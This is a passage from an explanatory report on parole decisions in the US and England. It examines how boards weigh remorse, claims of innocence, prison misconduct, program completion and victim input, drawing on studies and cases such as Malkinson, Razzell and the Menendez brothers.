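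Commissioners disagreed on some points. One deputy liked candidates to prepare thoroughly, because someone who prepares for a hearing will probably prepare for a job interview. Another complained that candidates now prepared too much, yet also advised them to go "over and over" their statements. Some welcomed the prosecutor as an expert on the crime, while others preferred not to have one there. Most rejected a lack of available classes as an excuse, though a few would accept a prisoner's own reading and book reports in place of classes.

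Young and Chimowitz conclude that because commissioners can't see remorse directly, they look at whether the prisoner has come to view the crime, the prison and himself as the justice system does. This fits most of the examples. But there are often also practical reasons to worry about a prisoner who disagrees with the justice system, such as a man who thinks his victim deserved to die.

### Twenty hearings

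Shammas sat in on 20 hearings at one men's prison in 2015 and 2016 and saw 10 of the state's 12 commissioners at work. The prison department decided which hearings an outsider could attend, so the sample isn't random. Panels granted parole in 5 cases and refused it in 11, and the other 4 were waived or postponed. The word "insight" appears 141 times in the transcripts.

Shammas argues that these hearings demand a performance in which the prisoner has to explain the causes of his crime in reflective, fairly formal language, sound spontaneous while doing it, and show that each cause is gone. One man said he was working through the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, and the deputy commissioner asked him to name the fourth. He correctly answered that it was taking inventory. The deputy then asked what he had put in his inventory, and asked again with growing irritation when the man didn't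 understand the question.

Some prisoners find this much harder than others. The 18 reading scores that Shammas could find averaged about the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Prisoners also have to recall events from decades ago, often without having studied their files, while the commissioners have the documents on a screen. Those documents can be wrong. One file listed 39 arrests that the panel, after a long discussion, could not find. One man had spent 26 years in a unit that isolates prisoners from almost all human contact. The commissioner acknowledged that the man had had little access to classes, but the deputy commissioner still criticized him for not knowing how to prevent a relapse.

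Shammas didn't test whether fluent prisoners were more likely to win parole, and 5 grants are too few to show it. The panel refused parole to one man it called articulate. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2023) has since reviewed outcome data and observed hearings, and it also identified parts of the process that could disadvantage some groups.

### Does remorse bear on risk?

*Remorse in Parole Hearings* (Bronnimann, 2020) collects the reasons for considering remorse. The most important for a parole board is that a remorseful person may be less likely to commit another crime. Another is that a person who condemns his own act deserves less punishment, though some scholars reply that nobody should get credit for feeling what he ought to feel. Remorse can also help victims, who may want to hear the person admit the harm. A public expression of remorse also reaffirms the community's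 rules, even if it isn't sincere.

Only the first reason fits the law in California and Washington, where boards must judge future danger. The evidence for it is mixed. A 1988 study of people on probation and a 2000 study of violent offenders in Canada found no significant link between expressed remorse and reoffending. Later research is more favorable. In two studies, young offenders who expressed remorse in meetings with their victims were less likely to reoffend. German researchers interviewed 1,243 young prisoners repeatedly and then followed them after release. Frequent guilt predicted less reoffending, and frequent shame predicted more.

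Guilt is about what a person did, while shame is about what kind of person he is. If the German result holds for older people serving life, a hearing that leaves a prisoner feeling worthless could do some harm. Young and Chimowitz also cite the criminologist Shadd Maruna's finding that people who had stopped offending were more likely than persistent offenders to blame their past crimes on outside circumstances that could change. Commissioners tend to treat such explanations as a bad sign.

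These studies mostly measured feelings or statements that didn't affect release. At a parole hearing everyone has a strong reason to express remorse, and most people probably do. This may be why an analysis of California hearings from 2007 to 2010, which Bronnimann describes, found that expressing remorse had no significant effect on the outcome. The analysis suggests that commissioners either gave remorse little weight or judged it by demeanor, which a transcript doesn't record. However, people whom the psychologist rated low risk throughout were more than twice as likely to win parole as those with at least one higher rating.

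Commissioners would therefore need to tell sincere remorse from insincere remorse, and there is little evidence that anyone can do this reliably. The psychiatrist Rocksheng Zhong interviewed 23 Connecticut judges and found that some took a hung head, eye contact or silence as a sign of remorse, while others took the same behavior as a sign of its absence. In an experiment, researchers filmed people describing real and faked remorse and coded their faces in every frame, at 30 frames per second. The fakers swung more between emotions and looked neutral less often, but nobody could code faces this way during a live hearing.

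In the most relevant test, from 1986, Ruback and Hopper had parole interviewers predict how well prisoners would do after release, first from the file alone and again after meeting them. Their predictions were less accurate after the interview. A 2009 Canadian study found that prisoners with high psychopathy scores were 2.5 times as likely to get conditional release as others, although the decision makers had the scores. Bronnimann suggests that these prisoners charmed the decision makers, which is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it.

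The psychologist Michael Proeve and the legal scholar Steven Tudor recommend judging remorse by looking for consistent signs over time and in different situations. This is better than relying on a speech, because years of sobriety or of work with victims' groups are harder to fake. Commissioners already do some of this. However, a panel can weigh these facts from the file without deciding what the prisoner feels.

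Even if boards could detect remorse perfectly, doing so might prevent few crimes. A state report, whose methods Shammas considers questionable, found that 4.8 percent of a group of released lifers had a new conviction within three years, against 51.5 percent of people released from fixed sentences. As an illustration, suppose that half of 1,000 released lifers had been unremorseful and that these were twice as likely to reoffend. The rates would then be 6.4 percent for them and 3.2 percent for the rest. A board that identified and refused every unremorseful person would have prevented 32 new convictions by keeping 500 people in prison, 468 of whom would not have been convicted of anything in those three years. People whom panels refuse may be riskier than those they release, so refusals could prevent more convictions than this, but they would have to prevent far more before remorse was a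 good guide to what any one prisoner would do.

### Washington: a standard tied to risk alone

In 2012, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Miller v. Alabama* that mandatory life without parole for children is unconstitutional. Washington's legislature responded in 2014 with a law that also covered other long sentences. Under *RCW 9.94A.730*, people who committed their crimes before 18 can ask for release after 20 years if they have no conviction for a later crime and no disqualifying misconduct in the past year.

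The Indeterminate Sentence Review Board decides. An expert first examines the person and estimates the chance of future crime. The board then has to order release, with whatever conditions it thinks suitable, unless it finds that the person is more likely than not to commit a new crime despite those conditions. In other words, the chance must be above 50 percent. In the New York probation study, only the high-risk group had a rearrest rate above that, so a petitioner would need to be about as risky as that group before the board could refuse. (The comparison is loose, because the Washington law covers any new crime and sets no time limit.)

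Gail Brashear committed a murder at 15 and was sentenced to 614 months, or about 51 years. She petitioned for release after serving 20 years. The evaluation rated her risk "very low to low," and her prison counselor spoke well of her. The board denied her petition in 2017, citing the seriousness of the crime, the prosecutor's opposition, and the fact that she had served less than half her sentence. According to the Washington Court of Appeals, the board also acknowledged her "good work" since 2008 but wanted her to complete more programs and move gradually to lower security before release.

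In December 2018, the court concluded in *Personal Restraint Petition Of: Gail Ann Brashear* (2018) that none of these reasons amounted to a finding that she would probably commit another crime, and it reversed the board's refusal to release her. The board then held a second hearing and released her.

The board wanted a gradual move out of a reasonable worry that someone who entered prison at 15 has never lived alone or held an ordinary job. A step-down could reduce the risk, but the law lets the board deal with it through conditions after release. In another case, the board found a man unlikely to reoffend but still delayed his release by 18 months so he could meet certain conditions. It then decided that he hadn't met them and was now likely to reoffend. The appeals court held in *Personal Restraint Petition Of Anthony Ryan Pugh* (2019) that the board had no authority to delay his release.

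David Dodge's case was harder. At 17, he had raped and killed a 12-year-old girl. Two of the risk tools rated him high, one of them based almost entirely on facts that can't change. But he scored well on a tool that measures protective factors, and he had gone 11 years without a serious rule violation. The psychologist rated his overall risk as moderate and listed conditions that could lower it.

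The board refused to release Dodge in 2018 for four reasons. Two were his risk classifications and one was how he handled stress. The fourth was his description of the crime, which the board thought played down what he had done and cast doubt on his understanding of his own risk factors. This fourth reason is the same as California's insight argument. In *In re Pers. Restraint of Dodge* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new hearing because the board had not started from a presumption of release or seriously considered conditions of release. The court couldn't check what Dodge had said about the crime, because nobody had given it a transcript. It also allowed the board to consider the facts of a crime as far as they bear on public safety, so the board could still make the same argument in future.

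### What a new standard changed

Washington's board released just under half of the people who petitioned under the law before the Brashear ruling and just under 85 percent afterward, though the law has not changed on this point since 2014. The board hears only about 15 such cases a year, so the increase amounts to roughly five more releases annually, and a change in the mix of petitioners could explain part of it. Still, the timing suggests that court enforcement affected releases much more than the standard's wording did.

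In *In the Matter of the Personal Restraint of: Donald E. Lambert* (2024), the appeals court found that the board had again failed to meaningfully apply the presumption of release. The case was decided under a companion law for people originally sentenced to life without parole. Prison Legal News reports that the court faulted the board for not being forward-looking.

Washington's board members focused on the crime partly out of habit. In recorded hearings from 2016 to 2019, they typically spent at least half the time on it, asking about details such as the caliber of the gun. They told petitioners that the board needed to compare their thinking at the time of the crime with their current thinking. It is fair to ask how a petitioner's thinking has changed, but members seldom asked this directly, and a petitioner can answer it without describing the crime in detail.

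| | California, life sentences with parole | Washington, long sentences for crimes before 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Unreasonable risk to society now | New crime more likely than not, even with conditions |
| Starting point | In practice, the prisoner must satisfy the panel | Release |
| Use of the crime | Only with a link to current danger | Only as it bears on public safety |
| When courts uphold a refusal | "Some evidence" of current danger | The board applied the presumption and weighed the evidence |

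Both states tell their boards to judge future risk, but Washington's test is much easier for a court to enforce, because a judge can check whether anything in the file supports a chance of reoffending above 50 percent. California's "unreasonable risk" test has no number attached, and a panel may consider even a 5 percent chance of another killing too high. Under that test, and with courts needing only "some evidence" to uphold a refusal, a doubtful remark about the crime can be enough. A bill before the California Legislature (2023) would replace the "some evidence" rule, letting courts uphold a refusal only on clear and convincing evidence of current danger, and would make the board publish the results of court challenges.

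California's commissioners can defend their vaguer test. Washington's law counts both shoplifting and murder as "new criminal law violations" and requires the release of someone with a 45 percent chance of committing one. A commissioner might reasonably think a much smaller chance of a killing should count for more. Commissioners also get blamed when someone they release commits a new crime, but almost never when they wrongly keep someone in prison. One told Shammas about lying awake over past decisions and scanning the news for the names of people the board had released.

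## Prisoners who maintain their innocence

A prisoner who says he didn't commit the crime can't tell a parole board why he did it or apologize for it. Commissioners like those in California treat an explanation and an apology as signs that a prisoner is safe to release. They may be right to worry about the lack of them if he is guilty, but an innocent prisoner may serve longer for telling the truth than a guilty one who confesses.

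Medwed (2008), in *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out the choice that an innocent person faces. Insisting on innocence lowers the chance of parole. Admitting guilt raises it, but it also creates a false confession that prosecutors can use if new evidence ever takes the case back to court. (The title borrows from game theory, although this dilemma has no second prisoner whose choice matters.)

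### American exonerees whom boards refused

Thomas Doswell, a prisoner in Pennsylvania, insisted on his innocence. The board refused him parole four times in eight years because he would not take responsibility for the crime. In 2005 a DNA test cleared him after about 20 years in prison.

A Utah judge found Bruce Goodman guilty in 1986 of murdering a woman he had been seeing, and the state supreme court upheld the verdict by three votes to two. Goodman maintained his innocence for years. At a parole hearing in 2000 he accepted responsibility but said he didn't remember the crime, and the board still refused him parole. Medwed thinks Goodman may only have stopped denying the murder. In 2004, DNA tests showed that none of the surviving samples from the scene came from him. The state's lawyers then cited his words to the parole board as one reason to doubt that he was innocent, but they agreed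 to let a court vacate the conviction because there was reasonable doubt. He left prison that November without a finding of innocence.

Some prisoners deny the crime and still get parole. Robert Fennell was serving 15 years to life in New York for a murder that his codefendant had sworn to committing alone. Fennell had help that few prisoners get. Medwed and colleagues at a law school clinic investigated his case, found no new evidence to take to court, and wrote to the parole board asking it not to hold his denial against him. The board, which had refused him before, released him.

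No one seems to have published a count of exonerees who had earlier been denied parole. Medwed's article mentions at least ten people who were denied parole and later freed by new evidence, including all five teenagers wrongly convicted in the Central Park jogger case. It also reports 212 DNA exonerations and more than 300 others over 19 years. These figures don't give a refusal rate, because Medwed was collecting examples and many of the other exonerees may never have had a parole hearing.

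In 2003 Britain's Parole Board granted parole in 24 percent of cases in which the prisoner maintained innocence, compared with 51 percent of all applications. The gap between those who denied guilt and those who admitted it must have been slightly wider, since the second figure includes both groups. These raw rates give only a rough idea of how much denying guilt hurts a prisoner's chances, because prisoners who deny their crimes may have committed different kinds of crimes and have probably completed fewer programs. A fair test would compare people with the same crime, risk score and prison record, and nobody seems to have published one. The California analysis of expressed remorse measured something different, because a prisoner can admit a crime without showing remorse.

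### Andrew Malkinson

In 2003 a man raped a woman in Greater Manchester, England. She picked Andrew Malkinson out of a police lineup. In 2004 a court convicted him and gave him a life sentence with a minimum term of seven years. After that, the Parole Board would decide whether to release him.

Malkinson's seven-year minimum term ended in about 2010, but the board did not release him until 2020. He always said he was innocent, and *Father of 6 imprisoned for rape following one of UK's worst miscarriages* (Pylas, 2026) attributes the extra ten years to his denial.

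Malkinson's denial probably lengthened his imprisonment by keeping him out of treatment. A man serving life for rape would normally show that he had become safer by completing a program about his offending. According to the Parole Board's *Guidance on prisoners who maintain their innocence* (2024), such programs historically relied heavily on the prisoner admitting guilt, so Malkinson could have taken part only by lying. However, his denial may not account for all ten years he served beyond the minimum, because a guilty man with the same sentence might also have been held past it.

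Andrew Malkinson's name stayed on the sex offenders register after he left prison. In July 2023 the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because DNA on the victim's clothing linked another man, Paul Quinn, to the attack. In June 2026 a judge sentenced Quinn to 21 years in prison, and he will be eligible for parole after 14. Quinn could serve less time for the rape than Malkinson did. In *Andrew Malkinson comment on the sentencing of Paul Quinn* (2026), a press release from APPEAL, the charity that helped to clear him, Malkinson said that for 17 years he did not know if he "would ever be released."

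### How denial affects the decision

Some boards openly count denial against a prisoner. The form Utah's board used to explain its decisions listed complete acceptance of responsibility as a mitigating factor and denial as an aggravating one. In New York, a man was convicted of killing his wife after entering an Alford plea, which lets a defendant accept a sentence without admitting the crime. The parole board later refused him parole for lacking remorse and insight. The state's highest court upheld the decision in 2000, reasoning that nobody had promised that the board would treat him as innocent.

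Ware, Blagden and Harper, in *Are categorical deniers different?*, cite estimates that 30 to 35 percent of imprisoned sex offenders deny the offense outright. Public Safety Canada's *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008) reported that most treatment programs would not accept such prisoners. A board can then refuse them parole for being untreated without mentioning the claim of innocence, though Medwed describes a Massachusetts board that cited both the claim and the lack of treatment when it refused a man whom DNA later exonerated.

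Maintaining innocence is now less of an obstacle to joining programs in England, where newer programs focus on a person's strengths and don't require an admission of guilt. Some prisoners still stay away because they fear that attending would look like a confession. Burtt (2022) reports in *Progression and parole* that maintaining innocence also affects prisoners' privileges and their relations with senior staff.

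Denial also leaves a gap in the psychologist's report. The psychologist normally asks what the prisoner was thinking and feeling before the crime, identifies what led to it, and judges whether those things have changed, but a prisoner who says he wasn't there can't answer the first question.

A jury convicted Glyn Razzell in 2003 of murdering his wife Linda, who had disappeared in March 2002. Police had found her blood in a car he had borrowed. Nobody has found her body, and he still suggests that she is alive. His minimum term ended in 2019.

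A psychologist who examined Razzell in 2017 found no personality disorder but recommended work on relationships, his wish to control others and the denial itself. In 2020 another psychologist proposed long individual therapy. Razzell did little, if any, accredited work of this kind because he saw no risk of violence to reduce, so his file contained little evidence that these concerns had been addressed. Despite his denial, he moved to an open prison, the lowest security category, in 2017, and later had a job and a flat outside.

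### Does denial predict reoffending?

Nearly all the research on whether denial is linked to reoffending is about sexual offending, and most of it finds no link. Public Safety Canada reports that sex offenders who deny their crimes commit new sexual offenses at the same rate as those who admit them, about 10 to 15 percent after five years. A meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon pooled nine studies of 1,780 people. According to slides from Carleton University, the effect of denial on sexual reoffending was d = 0.02, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so 0.02 is practically zero.

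The best evidence for boards' suspicion comes from Nunes, Hanson and colleagues (2007), in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*. They separated men by actuarial risk and found that denial worked in opposite directions. The Carleton slides give these rates of new sexual offenses:

| | Denied the offense | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| High risk | 15.7% | 26.6% |

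The top row matters most to a parole board because low-risk prisoners are usually the strongest candidates for release. But Ware and colleagues note that the low-risk result held only for men convicted of incest, and that denial did not improve prediction once the researchers accounted for a psychopathy checklist and a short risk scale. A board that relied on the table would also have to count denial in favor of high-risk men, and there is no sign that any board does this.

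Other studies don't strengthen the case for treating denial as a sign of risk. *Denial and Minimization Among Sexual Offenders* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2008) found that whether men denied or minimized their offenses after treatment did not predict new sexual offenses. However, in a subgroup of 102 men who had no further treatment, how much they minimized their offenses mattered in combination with their risk scores. In a 2015 study by Harkins and others, summarized by Ware and colleagues, men who denied responsibility committed fewer new sexual offenses whatever their risk level, although the link was not significant within particular types of offender.

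The reasons people deny their crimes may explain these results. Ware and colleagues compared 40 sex offenders in a Sydney prison who denied everything with 37 who admitted their crimes. The two groups had similar scores on the Static-99, the risk tool for sex offenders that Alabama also uses. Those who denied were more prone to shame and scored lower on antisocial and sadistic traits. In other studies, men who had stopped denying their crimes said they had done so mainly to avoid stigma and keep their families. A guilty man who lies to his wife about his crime may keep the marriage that helps him stay out of trouble.

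Some prisoners who deny their crimes are innocent, so the group's reoffending rate understates the risk posed by its guilty members, though probably not by much. If one in 20 were innocent and none of those reoffended, a 12 percent rate for the whole group would mean 12.6 percent for the guilty.

The larger problem is that the findings may not apply to other crimes. The Parole Board tells its members that there is not yet enough research on denial outside sexual offending. So there is fairly good evidence that boards should not have treated Malkinson's denial as a sign of danger, even if he had been guilty, but it doesn't establish whether denial matters in a case like Razzell's.

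### Accepting the verdict without refusing on denial alone

Boards reply that a judge or jury has already decided guilt, and that board members have no investigators to reopen the question. Some claims of innocence are also false, so a board that gave credit for such claims would reward some liars. The Massachusetts board refused Benjamin LaGuer parole partly because he would not admit a rape. He won prominent supporters, but a DNA test later linked him to the crime.

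The reply assumes that the courts will correct mistaken verdicts. In England a prisoner who has lost an appeal can apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send the case back to the Court of Appeal. The commission asked the barrister Chris Henley to review its handling of Malkinson's case. Pylas reports that the 2024 review found Malkinson might have been exonerated a decade before his release if not for the commission's failings.

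A board can also accept the verdict without holding the denial against the prisoner. English law partly takes this approach. In *Hepworth* (1997), a judge concluded that the board must assume guilt, but may not refuse parole only because a prisoner denies the crime, since its first duty is to assess risk. In *Oyston* (2000), the Court of Appeal added that denial is always a factor and may be a very significant one, but is not automatically conclusive.

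The board's 2024 guidance is more lenient than the courts. It describes denial as "not a valid measure of risk" and says it can even protect against reoffending. It also warns that prisoners can challenge a decision that seems to rest mainly on denial. Members get a list of nine possible reasons for denying a crime, including shame, family ties and a wish to conceal evidence. The list leaves out actual innocence because members must assume that the verdict was right.

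The rule against refusing release on denial alone has a large exception. *Hepworth* also held that the board may refuse in some cases of serious violence or sexual crime, where denial makes it impossible to assess the risk objectively. One man had served more than 15 years for murdering a baby and had always denied it. When the board refused him in 2020, he argued that it did so mainly because of his denial and had put him in a catch-22. A High Court judge rejected the challenge, according to Francis Taylor Building's *Challenge to Parole Board's Refusal to Grant Release Dismissed* (2021). American prisoners have even less protection. Medwed cites state courts that upheld refusals openly based in part on denial, and that rejected the argument that boards were forcing prisoners to incriminate themselves.

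Razzell's latest parole case tested the English rule. After a two-day hearing in January 2026, a panel that included a psychologist and a retired judge directed his release. The justice secretary then used a new power to send the decision to the High Court. In *Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell*, the judge, Cheema-Grubb (2026), wrote that denial neither bars release nor justifies further punishment. She had to decide whether she was satisfied that he posed no more than a minimal risk of serious harm. The factors she listed against him were his denial, his silence about the body, the lack of offense-focused work, unresolved questions about his insight and triggers, and a supervision plan that depended on his honesty. She quashed the release in August.

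Most of that list follows from the denial. A man who says he didn't kill his wife won't say where her body is or take a course on why he killed her. If he is guilty, as the court had to assume, each item is still a fair reason for concern. The case also involved allegations that he had been violent during the marriage, so denial was not the only issue. (Criminal courts had acquitted him of violence toward her.)

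The burden of proof makes the denial more damaging to the prisoner's case. An English panel has to be satisfied that the risk is minimal, so anything it can't assess counts against the prisoner. Where the law presumes release, as Washington's does for people sentenced as minors, the same missing information should count for much less.

Smith (2026), in *Can Claims of Innocence be a Pathway to Parole?*, gives the arguments on both sides of Razzell's case. A guilty man who has hidden a killing for over 20 years is very good at deceiving people, which is alarming for any woman he might later live with. But he may also be so invested in not being a murderer that he is very unlikely to commit another serious crime. Nobody has the data to choose between the two theories.

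Medwed proposes changes that would not require boards to decide who is innocent. Boards could judge empathy for the victim separately from admission of guilt, since an innocent person can still show empathy. They could refer plausible claims of innocence to organizations that investigate them. States could also limit the use of statements from parole hearings in later court cases. That might have helped Goodman, whose statements to the Utah board made prosecutors less willing to accept that he was innocent.

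## Program completion and prison misconduct

Prisoners can stay out of trouble and finish the programs that the prison offers, but they can't undo the crime, and innocent prisoners can't honestly give the account of it that boards want to hear. About half of state parole statutes mention conduct, programs, education or treatment in prison, according to Wang, who wishes boards gave these factors more weight. Weighing them also gives prisoners a reason to behave well. A risk score gives prisoners less reason to do so, because most of its items, such as earlier convictions, can't improve.

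### How Colorado measures readiness

Colorado's guideline puts most of these changeable things into its readiness level, which Ford describes as the average of five items:

- **Needs.** The LSI-R, a standard assessment, has 54 items covering areas such as work, money, housing, companions and drug use. Each problem adds a point. A total of 20 or less earns three readiness points, and 39 or more earns none.
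- **Positive influences.** Thirteen ratings from the same assessment, each from 0 to 3, describe what is going well in the person's life.
- **Programs.** The board member rates participation and progress as good, acceptable, weak or poor.
- **Treatment.** The member uses the same four ratings.
- **Parole plan.** The member rates the arrangements for housing, work, support and further treatment.

Even readiness is partly fixed. One of the ten areas in the LSI-R is criminal history, which the actuarial risk scale also counts.

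In fiscal 2023, members refused parole to 934 people against the guideline. The largest group, 325 people, had very low risk but low readiness. Of the 439 people in that cell of the grid, 204 had a file review, in which the member doesn't speak to the prisoner. Most people refused after a file review were due for mandatory release before their next hearing, so some of the 325 probably left prison soon afterward, whether or not they had finished a program.

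Holding very-low-risk people until they are "ready" probably prevents little crime. Even on the state's broad measure of reoffending, the five-year rate in the lowest band of the actuarial scale is only about 15 percent. If a program cut that rate by a fifth, which would be a good result, and the board held 100 of these people until they finished it, about three fewer of them would have a violation, arrest or filing. The benefit could be somewhat larger because the guideline's "very low" group includes people moved down from higher bands for age or good conduct. The argument for waiting is much stronger for high-risk prisoners, who have more risk to reduce.

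### How much misconduct delays release

In *Factors Affecting Colorado Parole Release Decisions*, which predates their work on the pandemic, Gaes and Laskorunsky (2022) measured how long people stayed in prison after first becoming eligible for parole. They used records of 95,580 releases between 1995 and 2020, after dropping about 16 percent of the eligible records. Most of the dropped records had eligibility dates before the person entered prison, because of time already spent in jail.

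They then used regression to compare people similar in age, sex, race, earlier imprisonment, offense seriousness and year of release. From 2012 they could also control for risk, readiness and misconduct. The misconduct estimates therefore cover only 2012 to 2020, and only the large "general" class of prisoners, who become eligible for parole after half their sentence.

| Difference between two otherwise similar prisoners | Extra days in prison after eligibility |
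|---|---|
| Serious misconduct in the past 12 months | 44 |
| Less serious misconduct in the past 3 months | 4 (not statistically significant) |
| Readiness one point worse, on a scale of 1 to 4 | 63 |
| Risk one point higher, on a scale of 1 to 8 | 74 |
| Most serious offense category rather than the least serious | 232 |
| Released in 2012 rather than 2020 | 140 |

Serious misconduct was associated with about six more weeks in prison, with a margin of error from 17 to 71 days. Only 2.5 percent of prisoners had serious misconduct on their records. The board may not have caused all of the delay, because prison officials can take away "good time" credit after a serious offense, which also postpones release. Gaes and Laskorunsky don't claim that any factor in the table caused a delay.

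They report that recent minor misconduct had no effect, but the risk score in their model already includes points for misconduct. The four days are only what a minor offense added beyond its effect on the score. If a minor offense raised that score by two points, as it does in the state's guideline, it would have been associated with a delay of about 150 days. The result suggests that the board rarely added a further penalty to the one in the score.

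The study also took each person's misconduct from their last hearing. If the board refused a man after a fight and released him 14 months later, following a year without misconduct, the study would count his long wait as that of a well-behaved prisoner. This would understate how much misconduct delayed release, though the researchers say that scores changed little between hearings.

The estimate for offense seriousness probably overstates how much the crime itself mattered. Gaes and Laskorunsky measured seriousness by the length of the sentence, and a longer sentence leaves more room for delay. Someone who becomes eligible halfway through a one-year sentence can serve at most six more months. Someone with a ten-year sentence can serve five more years. So the gap of 232 days reflects both the board's view of serious crimes and the time available for refusals. (In the smaller class of violent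 offenses, which the researchers analyzed separately, the gap between the least and most serious categories was narrower.)

The year of release was associated with a larger difference in waiting time than serious misconduct was. After adjusting for changes in the prison population, the researchers found that the average wait in the general class fell from almost a year in 2006 to about 150 days by 2020. They couldn't explain the decline. They also tested whether the board became more cautious after a parolee murdered Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prison system, in March 2013. They found no significant change between the 16 weeks before the murder and the 78 weeks after it, although the weekly averages varied too much to rule out a modest one. All the factors in the model together explain only about 12 percent of the variation in waiting times.

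### The Menendez brothers

Two California panels gave prison conduct much more prominence in August 2025. Erik and Lyle Menendez shot and killed their parents in Beverly Hills in 1989 and received sentences of life without parole in 1996. In May 2025 a judge reduced these to 50 years to life, which made the brothers eligible for parole because they were under 26 at the time of the crime. A separate panel of two commissioners heard each brother's case, and both panels denied parole for three years.

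Commissioner Robert Barton said that the main reason for denying Erik parole was his behavior in prison. The German broadcaster DW lists drug smuggling, cell phone use and violence in 1997 and 2011. *Both Menendez brothers were denied parole* (Ding, 2025) adds that he had helped a prison gang with a tax scheme around 2013. Erik said that he had wanted the gang's protection in a very violent yard and had no hope then of ever getting out.

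Lyle had broken fewer rules. His panel accepted that his remorse was genuine and called him "a model inmate in many ways," according to DW, but Commissioner Julie Garland said deception, minimization and rule breaking lay beneath the surface. He had two recent cell phone violations, one in March 2025. Garland also said prisoners who break rules are more likely to break rules outside prison.

The commissioners took phones seriously because prisoners can use them to order killings, move drugs and plan attacks on staff, an officer has to smuggle them in, and a gang may take a cut. Erik said that he used his phone to talk to his wife, watch videos and listen to music, so most of these dangers come from other prisoners' use of phones. The better argument for Barton's panel is that Erik admitted he had weighed the phone's benefits against the punishment and decided it was worth it. People on parole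 have to follow rules that they would rather break. But Erik had little to lose while serving life without parole, so his choices then may be a poor guide to how he would act with his freedom at stake. That excuse is weaker for Lyle's last violation, which came only two months before the judge made him eligible for parole.

The risk assessment had little influence. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, which opposed release, said psychologists had rated both brothers a moderate risk. Barton said he treated the rating as neutral, to the extent that he considered it at all. Ding cites a Prison Policy Initiative analysis in which California prisoners with that rating were granted parole 22 percent of the time. The brothers would therefore most likely have been denied parole even without the phones.

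The commissioners also discussed the crime at length. Barton said that killing his mother showed Erik was "devoid of human compassion" at the time, and Garland called the last shot at her callous. California panels can't refuse parole for the cruelty of a crime alone, but rule breaking can link an old crime to present danger, as "lack of insight" does. Garland mentioned that Lyle had lied to the police after the killings, and her word "deception" could describe both those lies and his secret phone.

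In September 2026 the board agreed to rehear both cases early. Associated Press' *Erik and Lyle Menendez eligible to face parole board again* (2026) gives the tentative date as March 2027, about 17 months sooner than expected. ABC News' *Menendez brothers granted early parole suitability hearing for March 2027* (2026) quotes the family as saying the brothers started a hospice program in prison. The next panels will again have to weigh such work against the violations. Wang cites the 2025 refusals as an example of a double standard, in which years of good behavior don't earn parole but a minor offense can prevent it, though two famous murder cases can't show how common this is.

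### Required programs that prisoners can't take

Prisoners have less control over whether they complete programs than over their own conduct. The parole board decides what a prisoner should complete, but the prison system runs the programs and decides who gets a place. Wang describes boards that grant parole on condition that the person finishes a program that has a long waiting list or that their prison doesn't offer. Board members may also question gaps in a prisoner's record caused by a transfer or an illness.

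Misconduct can keep a prisoner from finishing a program, because prison staff may respond to an offense by putting him in solitary confinement or removing him from a class. A single offense can then leave him with both a violation and an unfinished program when he comes before the board.

Under Nebraska's statute, the board can't refuse parole solely because the prison delayed a program or didn't offer it for operational reasons. The word "solely" weakens this protection, since a board can usually find a second reason. In West Virginia, a 2021 change in the law lets the board parole people who couldn't complete a required program if they can take it outside. The board can also waive the requirement if it would be an undue burden. People can therefore leave prison and still get the treatment. But the law doesn't require the board to release them, and the state's score sheet still penalizes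 waiting for a place almost as heavily as refusing the program.

Colorado's guideline gives a prisoner on a program waiting list the same rating as one with a good outcome. Board members can still refuse parole because they want the prisoner to have more treatment. In fiscal 2023, they refused parole to 446 people with low or very low risk and at least medium readiness, and mentioned treatment or related needs in 52.5 percent of those cases. Ford doesn't report how many of these people were waiting for a place in a program.

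### Do conduct and programs predict reoffending?

Colorado has tested its actuarial scale as a whole but has published much less about its parts. Ford reports an AUC of 0.75 for the version used in fiscal 2023. Disciplinary violations are one of the scale's items and presumably improve its predictions somewhat, but Ford doesn't report by how much. He gives no accuracy figure for the members' ratings of programs, treatment and parole plans.

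If people who finish programs reoffend less, the reason may be that they were more motivated or more stable from the start. Program completion would still help a board predict who will do well. But keeping someone in prison until they finish a program reduces crime only if the program changes people or if prison itself prevents crimes in the meantime. Gaes and Laskorunsky identify the effect of longer stays on reoffending as a question for future research.

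### Counting misconduct twice

Wang calls risk scores "somewhat redundant" because they include many factors that boards also weigh separately. In Colorado, one violation can count three times. It can add points to the actuarial score, raise the guideline's risk level through a separate item, and then appear among a member's reasons for rejecting a suggested release. (Alabama's sheet also adds points for misconduct to an actuarial risk level.)

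Suppose a man's actuarial score, which already counts his prison violations, puts him at medium risk, and his readiness is also medium. If his recent record is clean, the guideline lowers his risk to "low" and suggests release. If he committed a less serious prison offense two months ago, it raises his risk to "high" and suggests refusal. The guideline stops counting that offense separately after three months, but he may wait up to a year for another hearing.

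Counting misconduct again is justified if the second count adds information. A fight last month may reveal more about a man's current behavior than his ten-year total of violations, and a scale built mainly on fixed facts may give it too little weight. But the guideline's rules are policy choices, not statistical findings. To check whether a two-level increase is right, analysts would have to compare reoffending rates among people with the same actuarial score, with and without a recent violation. Without that comparison, a member who cites the violation a third time is probably exaggerating the risk.

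Counting the same factors twice can also help prisoners. When members release someone against the guideline, their reasons include low risk scores, short criminal histories and few violations, all of which the guideline already reflects.

A board could instead defend the extra weight as a way to keep order in prisons by rewarding good conduct. Prison officials can already punish misconduct by taking away good time, but Gaes and Laskorunsky found that officials in Colorado rarely do, so being refused parole may be the larger threat. The board would then be using parole decisions as discipline, and an accurate forecast of reoffending would not settle whether it should.

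## Victim statements and opposition to release

A prisoner can finish a program or keep a clean record, but can't control what the victim tells the board. Over several decades, U.S. boards have opened their decisions to input from victims, prosecutors and judges. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) describes victims' input as the most prominent of these and reports that it usually pushes boards toward denying release.

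### What victims may do

*Parole Release Hearings* (Alagood, 2015) reports that victims had a role in parole hearings in all fifty states. In 49 of them, victims could attend and make a statement, and in Pennsylvania they could send a written or videotaped one. At least three-quarters of states did not give the prisoner full access to the victim's submission.

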